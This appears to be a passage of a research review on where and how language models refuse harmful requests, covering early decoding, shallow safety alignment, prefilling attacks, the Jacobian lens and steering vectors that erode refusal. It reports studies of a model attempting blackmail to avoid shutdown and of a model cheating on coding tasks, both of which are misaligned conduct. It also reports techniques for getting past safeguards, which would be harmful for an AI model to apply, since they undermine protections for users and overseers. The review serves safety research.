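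Ghandeharioun and colleagues offer one comparison that supports their inference. When they used activation steering instead of early decoding, pooling the layers raised the response rate by only 4% on average over the rate at layer 13. The outcome of early decoding therefore depends more on the layer than the outcome of steering does. This could mean that safeguards are specific to requests, or just that early decoding is a noisier intervention.

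The response rate also measures only compliance. An automated judge recorded whether each reply started to answer or showed willingness to answer, so a willing opening sentence was enough to count. When people rated a sample of replies as safe or harmful, their agreement was α = 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Including the automated judge lowered it to 0.378. The team considers the judge a reasonable proxy because the two values are close, but both values are low enough to show that people often disagreed about whether a reply was safe or harmful. The agreement calculation left out replies that raters had marked as uninformative, and no one checked whether the remaining answers were correct.

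An earlier experiment in the same paper started only from refusals, 169 by Llama 2 13B and 157 by Vicuna 13B, another open chat model. The team decoded the first token from layers 1 to 5 and asked three people to rate each reply. Both models gave more harmful replies than before, especially Vicuna, but also more uninformative ones. This is a cleaner test of compliance because every case began as a refusal. However, the results fit poorly with the late-layer hypothesis, because the logit lens produces mostly nonsense at such early layers, so a harmful answer probably wasn't already readable there. One example of a harmful reply in the raters' instructions opens with the meaningless fragment "tery" and then starts to answer.

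### Steering the model's picture of the user

The researchers also found that a model's impression of the user affects whether it refuses. They wrote about 100 statements for each of several kinds of person, such as selfish, law-abiding or curious, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They used the difference between the model's mean activations for the two answers as a steering vector, which they added or subtracted at layer 13. As a control, they made a vector for a person who prefers coffee to tea. They made a refusal vector in the same way, from statements about declining to answer.

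Telling the model in words that the user was selfish lowered the response rate from 39% to 27%. Subtracting the selfish vector raised it to 53%, while subtracting the refusal vector raised it only to 42%. The paper reports these gains as 35% and 7.7% relative to the baseline, which amount to 14 and 3 requests. To see why subtracting the selfish vector worked, the team asked the model to describe the motives behind a request. With the vector subtracted, the model described more innocent motives.

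It is surprising that an indirect intervention worked better than a direct one, but it may not have been so indirect. At layer 13 the selfish and refusal vectors had a cosine of 0.88, so they pointed in much the same direction. The refusal vector was also unusual because it came from questions about refusing rather than requests that the model refuses. The usual refusal direction has a much stronger effect. The result also did not carry over to Gemma 7B in preliminary tests that pooled the layers. There the response rate was 61% with the selfish vector subtracted and 59% with it added, while with the coffee vector it was 58% for one sign and 78% for the other.

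The team then combined early decoding with each kind of persona, prompted or steered, and again counted success at any later layer. Response rates were on average 88% higher, in relative terms, than with the persona alone. The table shows some of the steered cases.

| Steering at layer 13 | Steering alone | With early decoding at any later layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 55% |
| Refusal vector subtracted | 42% | 77% |
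| Selfish vector subtracted | 53% | 79% |
| Coffee vector added | 45% | 70% |
| Coffee vector subtracted | 40% | 77% |

Subtracting the vector for liking coffee, which has nothing to do with crime, worked as well as subtracting the refusal vector and almost as well as the best persona. Most of the gain in the last column therefore seems to come from disturbing the model and trying many times, and little from what the vector represents.

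### Stored answers or a safeguard on the first words

Early decoding mixes up how many layers a vector has passed through with how much of the answer the model has written. The method reads from an earlier layer, but it changes only the first token. All 40 layers, including those that supposedly contain the safeguards, then process every token that follows. If the safeguard layers checked the whole answer for harm, they should have stopped it at the second or third word. They often didn't, which suggests that the safeguard mostly affects how an answer begins.

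Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Training can bring the product close to zero by suppressing only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first token has probability 0 and the rest, given the first, have probability 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer by itself, but it gives the whole answer once something else supplies the first token.

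Several of their measurements fit this description. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. A model needs very little training to look safe, because it has already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. The researchers also compared the chat model with the base model token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(w)/p(w)) over tokens drawn from q, where q and p are the two models' probabilities. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones.

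The chat model was correspondingly easy to divert by prefilling. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, and given the first forty, it did so 57% of the time. Qi and colleagues then trained it on ordinary instructions and on examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. The two rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. Shallowness therefore results from how developers train models, and training can reduce it.

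Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why ordinary training tends to affect mainly the first words of a refusal. When a model learns from an example refusal, training raises the score of each token in it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the opening "Sorry" has a probability of 0.02, this factor is 0.98. If a word near the end already has a probability of 0.97, the factor is only 0.03. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that where the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, training's initial influence on that position is at most proportional to √(2ε).

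Their own measurements show that this is only a tendency. In two base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, so the model can still learn a fair amount from later tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds two causes. People put refusals at the beginning of what they write, and developers penalise a model during training for moving far from its original behaviour, which favours the smallest change that works.

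It would help to separate the explanations if researchers forced a neutral first word unrelated to any early layer, or decoded every word of the answer from the earlier layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report neither control. Their experiment shows that the model could start answering some requests it had refused, so safety training hadn't eliminated its ability to respond. It doesn't show that the early layers already contained harmful text. Better evidence for stored content would be a correct answer that appears partway through the layers, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports for multiple-choice questions, or a revealing concept in the vectors, which *DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for with the Jacobian lens.

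### Newer tests of where refusal happens

No replication of early decoding on a newer model appears to have been published, but several groups have tested the underlying idea in other ways. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computing time by skipping some of its upper 16 layers. Skipping raised the share of harmful replies on one set of requests from 8% to 42%. Restoring the skipped layers while the model read the request lowered the share to 10%, but restoring them only while it wrote the answer left it at 36%. In another test, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone cut the share from 50% to 22%, while restoring layer 32, the last, made no difference.

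In the same model, a probe could rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time by layer 16. When Li and Harris skipped a single later layer, six refusals became harmful answers and 170 remained refusals. So part of the processing that produces refusals comes after harm is detectable, as the late-layer hypothesis predicts. But this processing happens just above the middle of the network, and no single layer is responsible for most refusals.

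Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found even less evidence that safeguards sit in the last layers. They copied parameters from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counted the resulting refusals. In one pair, copying the last five layers produced 8 refusals to 100 harmful requests, the same number as copying the first five. Copying the upper half of the layers produced 44, and copying the lower half produced 24. In the other pair, tested on only 30 requests, copying the lower half produced 18 refusals and copying the upper half produced none. The researchers also added multilayer perceptrons from four layers at a time, choosing the group that helped most at each step, and they chose layers 8 to 11 first in every test.

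Refusal words appear in a model's late layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that "sorry" first became the top candidate at layers 22 to 23 of 28. The paper warns that this does not locate the decision to refuse, which may come well before the word becomes readable. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again for every new token restored much of the refusal behaviour. Refusal in that model evidently builds up over successive words as well as successive layers.

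Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, fit the original account worst. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the chain of thought influences whether four open models refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on a reasoning model and found that the deepest layers favoured "Okay" and pushed refusal words down, even when the model went on to refuse. Decoding the first token from an earlier layer would have a quite different effect in reasoning models, because that token only opens the reasoning.

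### Early layers as an alarm

Early layers also contain information that helps defenders. In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In the early layers of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the vectors for jailbreaks resembled those for harmful requests that the models refuse. In later layers they moved closer to those for harmless requests. Classifiers trained on the early vectors identified jailbreaks with over 80% accuracy up to layer 12. On this evidence, the models represent a jailbreak as harmful in early layers and less so in later ones, which is almost the reverse of harmful content passing through a late filter.

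Their defence stores two average vectors at each early layer, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. It compares a new prompt with both averages at each of these layers, and refuses if the prompt is closer to the harmful average at enough of them. It reduced the success of ten jailbreak methods by about 85% across three models. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) applies the same general idea to prompts and replies, and compares it with separate guard models that only classify text as harmful or safe.

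Newer models still need something of this kind. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to under 10% in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed helped only partly. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained that way refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the set of requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by having the model explicitly assess the conversation before answering.

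Zhang and colleagues instead read the model's internal vectors while it is writing, at points where they periodically insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A simple probe on these vectors separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy and stopped nearly all the harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens. Without a probe, letting Claude Sonnet 4 write a few words after the inserted tokens restored its refusal rate to over 95%.

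## Reading dangerous concepts behind a refusal

Two models can refuse the same requests equally often and still differ in what their internal vectors contain. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues looked for such a difference by training pairs of models that behaved alike but had different histories. They then compared the words a researcher could read from each model's vectors while it refused.

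### Two histories with the same final training

The researchers made two copies of the same model. They gave one copy only safety training, using safe answers to 1,000 requests. They first trained the other on harmful answers to the same requests, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated this three times for each of three sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) of Qwen1.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024.

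All the copies ended up complying with almost none of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The highest average rate of harmful compliance was 0.4%, in the smallest models with the harmful history. A developer who looked only at the answers could not have told the histories apart.

The comparison does not control for extra training. The copies with the harmful history trained on twice as many examples, and no third copy trained first on 1,000 ordinary answers. Some of the difference within a pair could therefore come from practice at answering questions, regardless of what the answers contained. The harmful phase also updated the model about 250 times, once after every 4 examples, while safety training updated it about 16 times, once after every 64. Longer safety training might have left fewer traces of the harmful training.

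### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens reads early layers poorly because it assumes that they represent a concept in the same direction as the final layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct the problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

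Suppose one number in an intermediate vector changed slightly. Each number in the final layer's vector would then change by some amount, and a table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. A change at one token can also affect the vectors of later tokens, so the team included those effects. They averaged the tables over the tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts to get one matrix J for each layer:

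J at layer n = average of ∂(final vector at this token or a later one) / ∂(vector at layer n)

probabilities at layer n = softmax(W J h), with h taken from layer n.

Both lenses also rescale the vector just before multiplying it by W. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens formula.

For example, suppose a middle layer stores the concept "chess" in the first of two numbers, but the output step reads it from the second. The row of W for "chess" is (0, 1), and the row for an unrelated word, "the", is (1, 0). For h = (4, 1), the logit lens gives "chess" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 5% and 95%. If the later layers swap the two numbers, J also swaps them, turning h into (1, 4), so the Jacobian lens gives "chess" 95%.

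The averaging removes the peculiarities of individual texts and keeps what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output. However, J is only an approximation, because a vector's effect in a real model varies with the context and is not linear.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the component for "spider" with one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using the information. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such prompts. Across six sets of prompts, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate word more reliably than the logit lens, although the advantage was modest on two sets.

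*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a modest advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, in a model called Minerva-7B. In layers 61% to 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens detected suppressed words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. Attempts at replication have had mixed results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of Anthropic's findings on an open-weight model, as reported in the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite outcome on a much older model. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how their findings depend on model size, which is a reason for caution about the smallest Qwen models.

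### Counting dangerous words

Yang and colleagues gave the models 800 harmful requests, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard, including violence, privacy abuse and deception. They applied the lens to the first token of each answer and to the tokens a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Each reading listed the 20 most probable words.

Another language model judged every word without knowing which copy or layer it came from. In one pass it rated whether the word named something concrete and relevant to the request, and in a separate pass it assigned the word a role. A word counted as dangerous only if it named a harmful goal or consequence, or a means of achieving one. Words that only expressed recognition of the danger, or related to preventing it, did not count. Excluding them strengthens the method, because recognising harm is part of refusing.

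The measure for each pair of copies is then

difference = average dangerous words per list with the harmful history − the same average without it.

The average covers the layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network, a range the researchers chose after examining a pilot run.

People also checked the relevance ratings on 700 request-word pairs. The main annotator confirmed 107 of 110 top ratings that the automated judge had given to explicit hazard terms. Nobody checked the roles in this way, so the distinction between recognising a danger and naming a means to it depends only on the automated judge.

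### A tenth of a word

The next table gives the difference for one training run at each size, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reading method | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | +0.111 (0.073 to 0.151) | +0.121 (0.049 to 0.198) | +0.100 (0.032 to 0.169) |
| Logit lens | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.005) | +0.052 (0.018 to 0.086) | +0.035 (0.014 to 0.055) |
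| One Jacobian lens, fitted to the starting model | +0.136 (0.095 to 0.174) | +0.302 (0.233 to 0.371) | +0.242 (0.175 to 0.309) |

When the Jacobian lens was fitted to each copy, a harmful history added about one dangerous word to every ten lists of twenty words. The intervals reflect variation between requests but not between training runs, and these runs showed larger differences than average. Across all three runs, the published figures for the eight hazards imply differences of about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 dangerous words per list for the three model sizes. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of hazard and model size, and the exceptions include cyber abuse in the largest model.

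Yang and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens at detecting the difference. It produces a larger difference, but nobody knows the correct count, so the larger difference may not be more accurate. Using a single Jacobian lens for both copies more than doubled the difference in the two larger models. The effect therefore has the same sign with either choice of Jacobian lens, but its size depends heavily on that choice.

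The two copies were almost indistinguishable at the first layer and differed most in intermediate and later layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference peaked at 0.255 near the midpoint. The early layers may also have differed in ways the lens did not detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that the lens works best within a certain range of layers, and in Anthropic's models its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

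Three of the four readings come after the model has started its answer. The two copies may word their refusals differently, so some of the difference between their readings could reflect what each copy had just written. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026), which also applies the lens to harmful and safe prompts, avoids this problem by taking every reading at the last token of the prompt.

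### What the recovered words reveal

The most persuasive examples are words that appear in neither the request nor the refusal. When asked how to lie on a job application, a 4-billion-parameter copy with the harmful history refused, but the lens showed "misleading". When asked for help cheating on a calculus test, the lens showed "secret". After the researchers trained the model on 200 more harmful examples, it answered both requests, and its answers contained those words.

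But the researchers chose their six examples partly because the words matched. The chosen word appeared in between 1 and 13 of the 72 lists for each request. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* similarly argues that the lens is finding something significant in Anthropic's results, but that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. "Misleading" is also an obvious word to associate with lying, so its presence is weak evidence that the model could help anyone lie well.

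Other counted words may come from the request itself, because the scoring did not exclude words that appeared in it. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept made it appear in the lens readings almost as reliably as telling the model to concentrate on it. This effect alone cannot explain a difference between two copies of the model that read the same text. However, harmful training could have strengthened the effect, or the association between a request and related words.

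Either way, the lens recovered only readable concepts, in the form of a list of separate words. The list contains no quantities or order of steps, and it does not show how the model connects the concepts. Yang and colleagues did not remove or swap the words, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider", so there is no evidence that these words influenced what the models did.

### How quickly harmful behaviour returned

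The researchers then trained both copies on up to 1,000 harmful examples and measured how often they complied with the HarmBench requests.

| Size and history | Before | After 200 examples | After 400 | After 800 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, safety training only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion, harmful history | 0.4% | 25.4% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 29.6% |
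| 4 billion, safety training only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 36.1% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion, harmful history | 0.0% | 44.8% | 45.9% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion, safety training only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 49.5% | 45.8% |
| 7 billion, harmful history | 0.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 54.4% | 51.5% |

The effect is clearest at 4 billion parameters, where the copy with the harmful history was about 12 percentage points more compliant after 200 examples. The gap had disappeared by 800 examples, so in this model the history affected how fast harmful behaviour returned but not how much of it returned. At 7 billion parameters the initial gap was only 4 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 7 to 8 points across individual runs.

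The model's earlier training affected harmful compliance less than the new training did. Two hundred examples raised the largest model's rate of harmful compliance from almost zero to 43%, even when it had never trained on harmful answers before. These figures measure only whether an automated classifier judged that the model complied.

If the word counts predicted which models would turn harmful fastest, developers could use them as a warning before any further training. The 4-billion-parameter models had the largest difference in words and the largest early difference in compliance, but three model sizes are too few to establish a link. Yang and colleagues describe a regression on 400 reserved prompts that could test for a link more directly, but report no result.

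### Evidence from larger models

Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment on harmful requests that a model refuses. Their nearest example is a user who mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While Claude was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a standard dose, it showed "safe" and "safely". When the same model was tested before its assistant training, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" at that point for both doses. This difference is evidence that training added an internal safety assessment. The warnings reveal no suppressed instructions, and the scoring used for Qwen would probably count them as recognition of harm.

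In another experiment, they examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then received safety training. It now behaved well in ordinary chat but still misbehaved on some longer coding tasks. On 40 routine coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's answers, but essentially none in a clean comparison model. Safety training had reduced this signal but not eliminated it. Traces of earlier training can therefore survive in a larger model too, although here some of the bad behaviour also survived.

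The lens can also help bring back behaviour that a model does not normally show. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but did so in none of 180 runs. The lens readings included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. The researchers found the directions for those and related words by reading the model's internal states. When they ablated these directions, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The ablation exposed a harmful tendency, but not new knowledge or skill.

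Anthropic says in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, that it is optimistic the lens can catch safety problems that other monitoring misses. However, most of the evidence about training history comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how easy such models are to interpret depends strongly on how they were trained, so a harmful history acquired by accident might be harder to read. The experiments also had clean models for comparison. Someone who downloads a model with an unknown training history usually has no clean version to compare it with, which makes it hard to tell whether a given number of dangerous words is unusually high.

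## Truthfulness tools that weaken refusal

Developers can also steer a model simply to make its everyday answers more accurate. Tools for this work partly by bringing out facts that the model has learned but would otherwise misstate, as steering towards accuracy did with censored Chinese models. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that both of the truthfulness tools it tested made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, more willing to answer harmful requests.

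### Two truthfulness tools

Inference-time intervention works on attention heads. The attention component of each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Researchers look for heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. While the model writes, they push each of these heads towards the outputs typical of true answers:

new head output = head output + αd.

Here d is the truthful direction for that head and α is the strength. The method is activation steering applied to selected heads instead of the whole residual stream.

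The other tool, TruthX, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it. Training separates truthful from untruthful answers in the compressed space. TruthX moves the model's vectors towards the truthful side as the model writes.

Both tools raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, but they also made it answer more of the harmful requests in AdvBench and in StrongReject, a similar set of about 300. An automated classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe, so the results measure compliance. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether steering a model towards the truth also makes its answers to harmful requests more accurate, which would matter more to someone trying to misuse it.

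They also applied inference-time intervention to three sizes of Llama 2 chat. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters then answered 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, and 14%, 24% and 8% of StrongReject requests, with no consistent trend by size. The paper gives no rates for the unaltered models, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model refused every AdvBench request as written, so its 9% is probably an increase.

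### Steering along a single direction

The researchers then tried a simpler intervention. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to make the model give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They restricted the adapter to rank 1, which means that its matrix is the product of two vectors, b and a. Its effect on any input x is

(baᵀ)x = (a·x)b.

The adapter therefore always adds some multiple of b, so b serves as a single direction for hallucination. Steering with a negative strength pushes the model away from hallucination. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered and its score on TruthfulQA questions not used in training.

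| Strength | AdvBench, answered | StrongReject, answered | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

The scores can be compared only with others in the table, because the same unaltered model gets 34.8% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA later in the paper.

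At the strongest setting, the TruthfulQA score had almost doubled and the model answered three quarters of the AdvBench requests. But the two did not rise at the same rate. At −2, truthfulness was up 1.2 percentage points and AdvBench compliance was up 1.4. Moving from −2 to −3 added another 4.6 points of truthfulness and almost 26 points of compliance. A developer who stopped at −2 would have kept refusal nearly intact but gained very little truthfulness.

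The table has no results for the same vector at +3 or +5, which would be a useful control. If a strong push towards hallucination also broke refusal, the size of the push would explain the effect better than its direction. The only positive strength in the table is too weak to settle this, since compliance hardly changed at −1 either.

### Heads that may serve both functions

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that some attention heads carry signals for both hallucination and refusal. Turning down such a head to reduce hallucination would then weaken refusal too. To find the heads involved, they switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

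I(answer) = log P(answer) with the head − log P(answer) without it

C = I(wrong answer) − I(right answer).

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, then C = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the head supports the wrong answer more than the right one. The researchers used the same measure to compare a refusal with a harmful reply. They report a notable overlap between the heads that support hallucination and those that support refusal. Steering towards truthfulness reduced the influence of both groups.

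As a test, the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, and the model answered many more harmful requests. This shows that refusal depends on those heads, but it is weaker evidence that truthfulness steering breaks refusal through them. They also increased the relative contribution of heads that do not support refusal, which may have caused part of the effect. They report no comparison with suppressing 20 random heads or 20 heads that support only refusal.

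The search method may also have exaggerated the overlap. In both searches, the model chose between options labelled A and B, so a head that helps with multiple-choice questions in general could appear in both lists. The refusal search also used only 157 requests, all ones on which steering had already broken refusal. A more direct test would steer the model towards truthfulness while holding the shared heads at their original outputs. If refusal returned and the truthfulness gain remained, the explanation would be much more convincing.

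### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken refusal as well, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the same shared heads. Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder to split the outputs of those heads into features. They keep the features specific to refusal and stop fine-tuning from changing the model along them. If g is the update that training would normally make, the altered update is

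new g = g − (part of g that lies in the space of refusal features).

This is the projection from directional ablation, but applied to the training update, where it preserves refusal.

After ordinary adapter fine-tuning on commonsense questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2.9% of the AdvBench requests without the protection and 0.6% with it. When the researchers added harmful examples equal to 10% of the harmless data, the rates rose to 55.2% without it and 4.0% with it. The protection lowered average accuracy on seven ordinary tasks by between one and two points. The paper reports a gain of about 19 points over its simplest baseline, whose average it gives as 56.2%. But the seven scores listed for that baseline average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points.

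Here the researchers did include a random control, protecting 100 randomly chosen features per layer. AdvBench compliance was then 3.1% after harmless fine-tuning and 40.0% after mixed fine-tuning, so the choice of features mattered. The model with the selected features protected scored slightly higher than the original on multiple-choice TruthfulQA (36.5% against 34.8%), so better truthfulness need not come with weaker refusal. However, the remedy applies to fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test it with inference-time intervention, TruthX or the hallucination direction.

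### Random and harmless steering vectors

Refusal might also break because strong steering disturbs the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel* by steering models with 1,000 random directions, one at a time, on 100 harmful requests that the models normally refused. They applied each direction at the middle layer, at strengths chosen to leave general ability mostly intact. An automated judge counted incoherent answers as safe.

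On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for requests about economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception. In a separate test on a single request, the strongest random steering raised Llama's rate to 18%. Falcon3-7B's rate peaked at 3% and then fell because stronger steering made its answers incoherent. Steering worked best in early and middle layers and much worse in late ones.

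Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, the kind of vector a developer might use to control topic or style. The average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6%. Steering with 817 of the features produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 did so for at least five. Many of the features that produced the most harmful answers represented harmless aspects of grammar or style. No feature worked on more than 35 requests, and success on one kind of request poorly predicted success on another. Testing a feature on a few examples therefore cannot show that it is safe.

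These rates are far below the 74.8% in the truthfulness experiment, which suggests that the direction of the hallucination vector matters. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different versions of Llama 3, different requests and different scales of strength. Measuring how much of the 74.8% comes from disturbance alone would require testing random vectors of the same length in the same model.

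Vectors with a practical purpose can do more damage. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one from harmless instructions with and without a request for output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to 400 HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%.

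The researchers built a second vector to make models more compliant by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, again using only harmless instructions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model from the truthfulness experiment, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% and raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This vector is a less neutral control than the JSON vector because contrasting refusals with compliant replies makes it close to steering against refusal itself.

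Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated method, which rewrites a request until the model answers, succeeded 77% of the time on Llama 2 without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The method required no access to the model's internals, since the developer had already applied the vector.

Xiong and colleagues suggest a simple way in which an unrelated vector could do this. Suppose a model refuses when a harm score, w·h, is above some threshold. After steering, the score is

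w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

Every request's score shifts by the same amount. If the threshold is 0 and the shift is −3, a harmful request that scored 2 now scores −1, and the model answers it. The model still refuses a request that scored 5, because it now scores 2. Such a threshold could also explain why compliance in the truthfulness experiment barely changed at first and then jumped between −2 and −3.

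Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, which fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects how answers begin. The researchers also used t-SNE to plot the internal vectors of harmful requests in two dimensions. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the points fell on the harmless side of a dividing line, and after JSON steering, 58.2% did. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE can distort distances between points.

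### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and self-awareness, on six models. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple jailbreak prompts, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect. General disruption of the model would not produce that pattern, because steering in either direction would then weaken refusal.

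The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on safety well. In five of the six models, under one type of jailbreak, the correlation between the cosine of that angle and the change in harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction weakened safety, and those that pointed along it made the model safer. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors. In the smallest model, the correlation disappeared under that jailbreak but held in the other two test conditions.

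When Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector, the average effect on safety shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Most of the effect must therefore come from the rest of the vector. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector into something that affects refusal.

Overlap with a single refusal direction cannot explain why random vectors weaken refusal either. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any fixed direction. Korznikov and colleagues also found cosines near zero between the refusal direction and the harmful sparse autoencoder features. Refusal probably weakens in at least two ways, through overlap with the refusal direction and through disturbance elsewhere in the model. Mahmoud and colleagues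 do not report the angle between their hallucination direction and the refusal direction, so it is unknown how much each contributed to their result.

A later method, from *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), is meant to find the damaging part of a steering vector without assuming where it lies. It learns a direction to remove from the vector by the same projection, chosen to restore as much refusal of harmful requests as possible. The new vector must keep nearly all of the intended effect and must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers, mostly under jailbreaks.

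| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little in two of the three models, while removing the learned one brought all three close to or below their unsteered rates. So for these traits, most of the damage to refusal could be separated from the intended effect. The same may be true of truthfulness, but Li and Kasneci did not test a truthfulness vector.

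### Why layer contrast should behave differently

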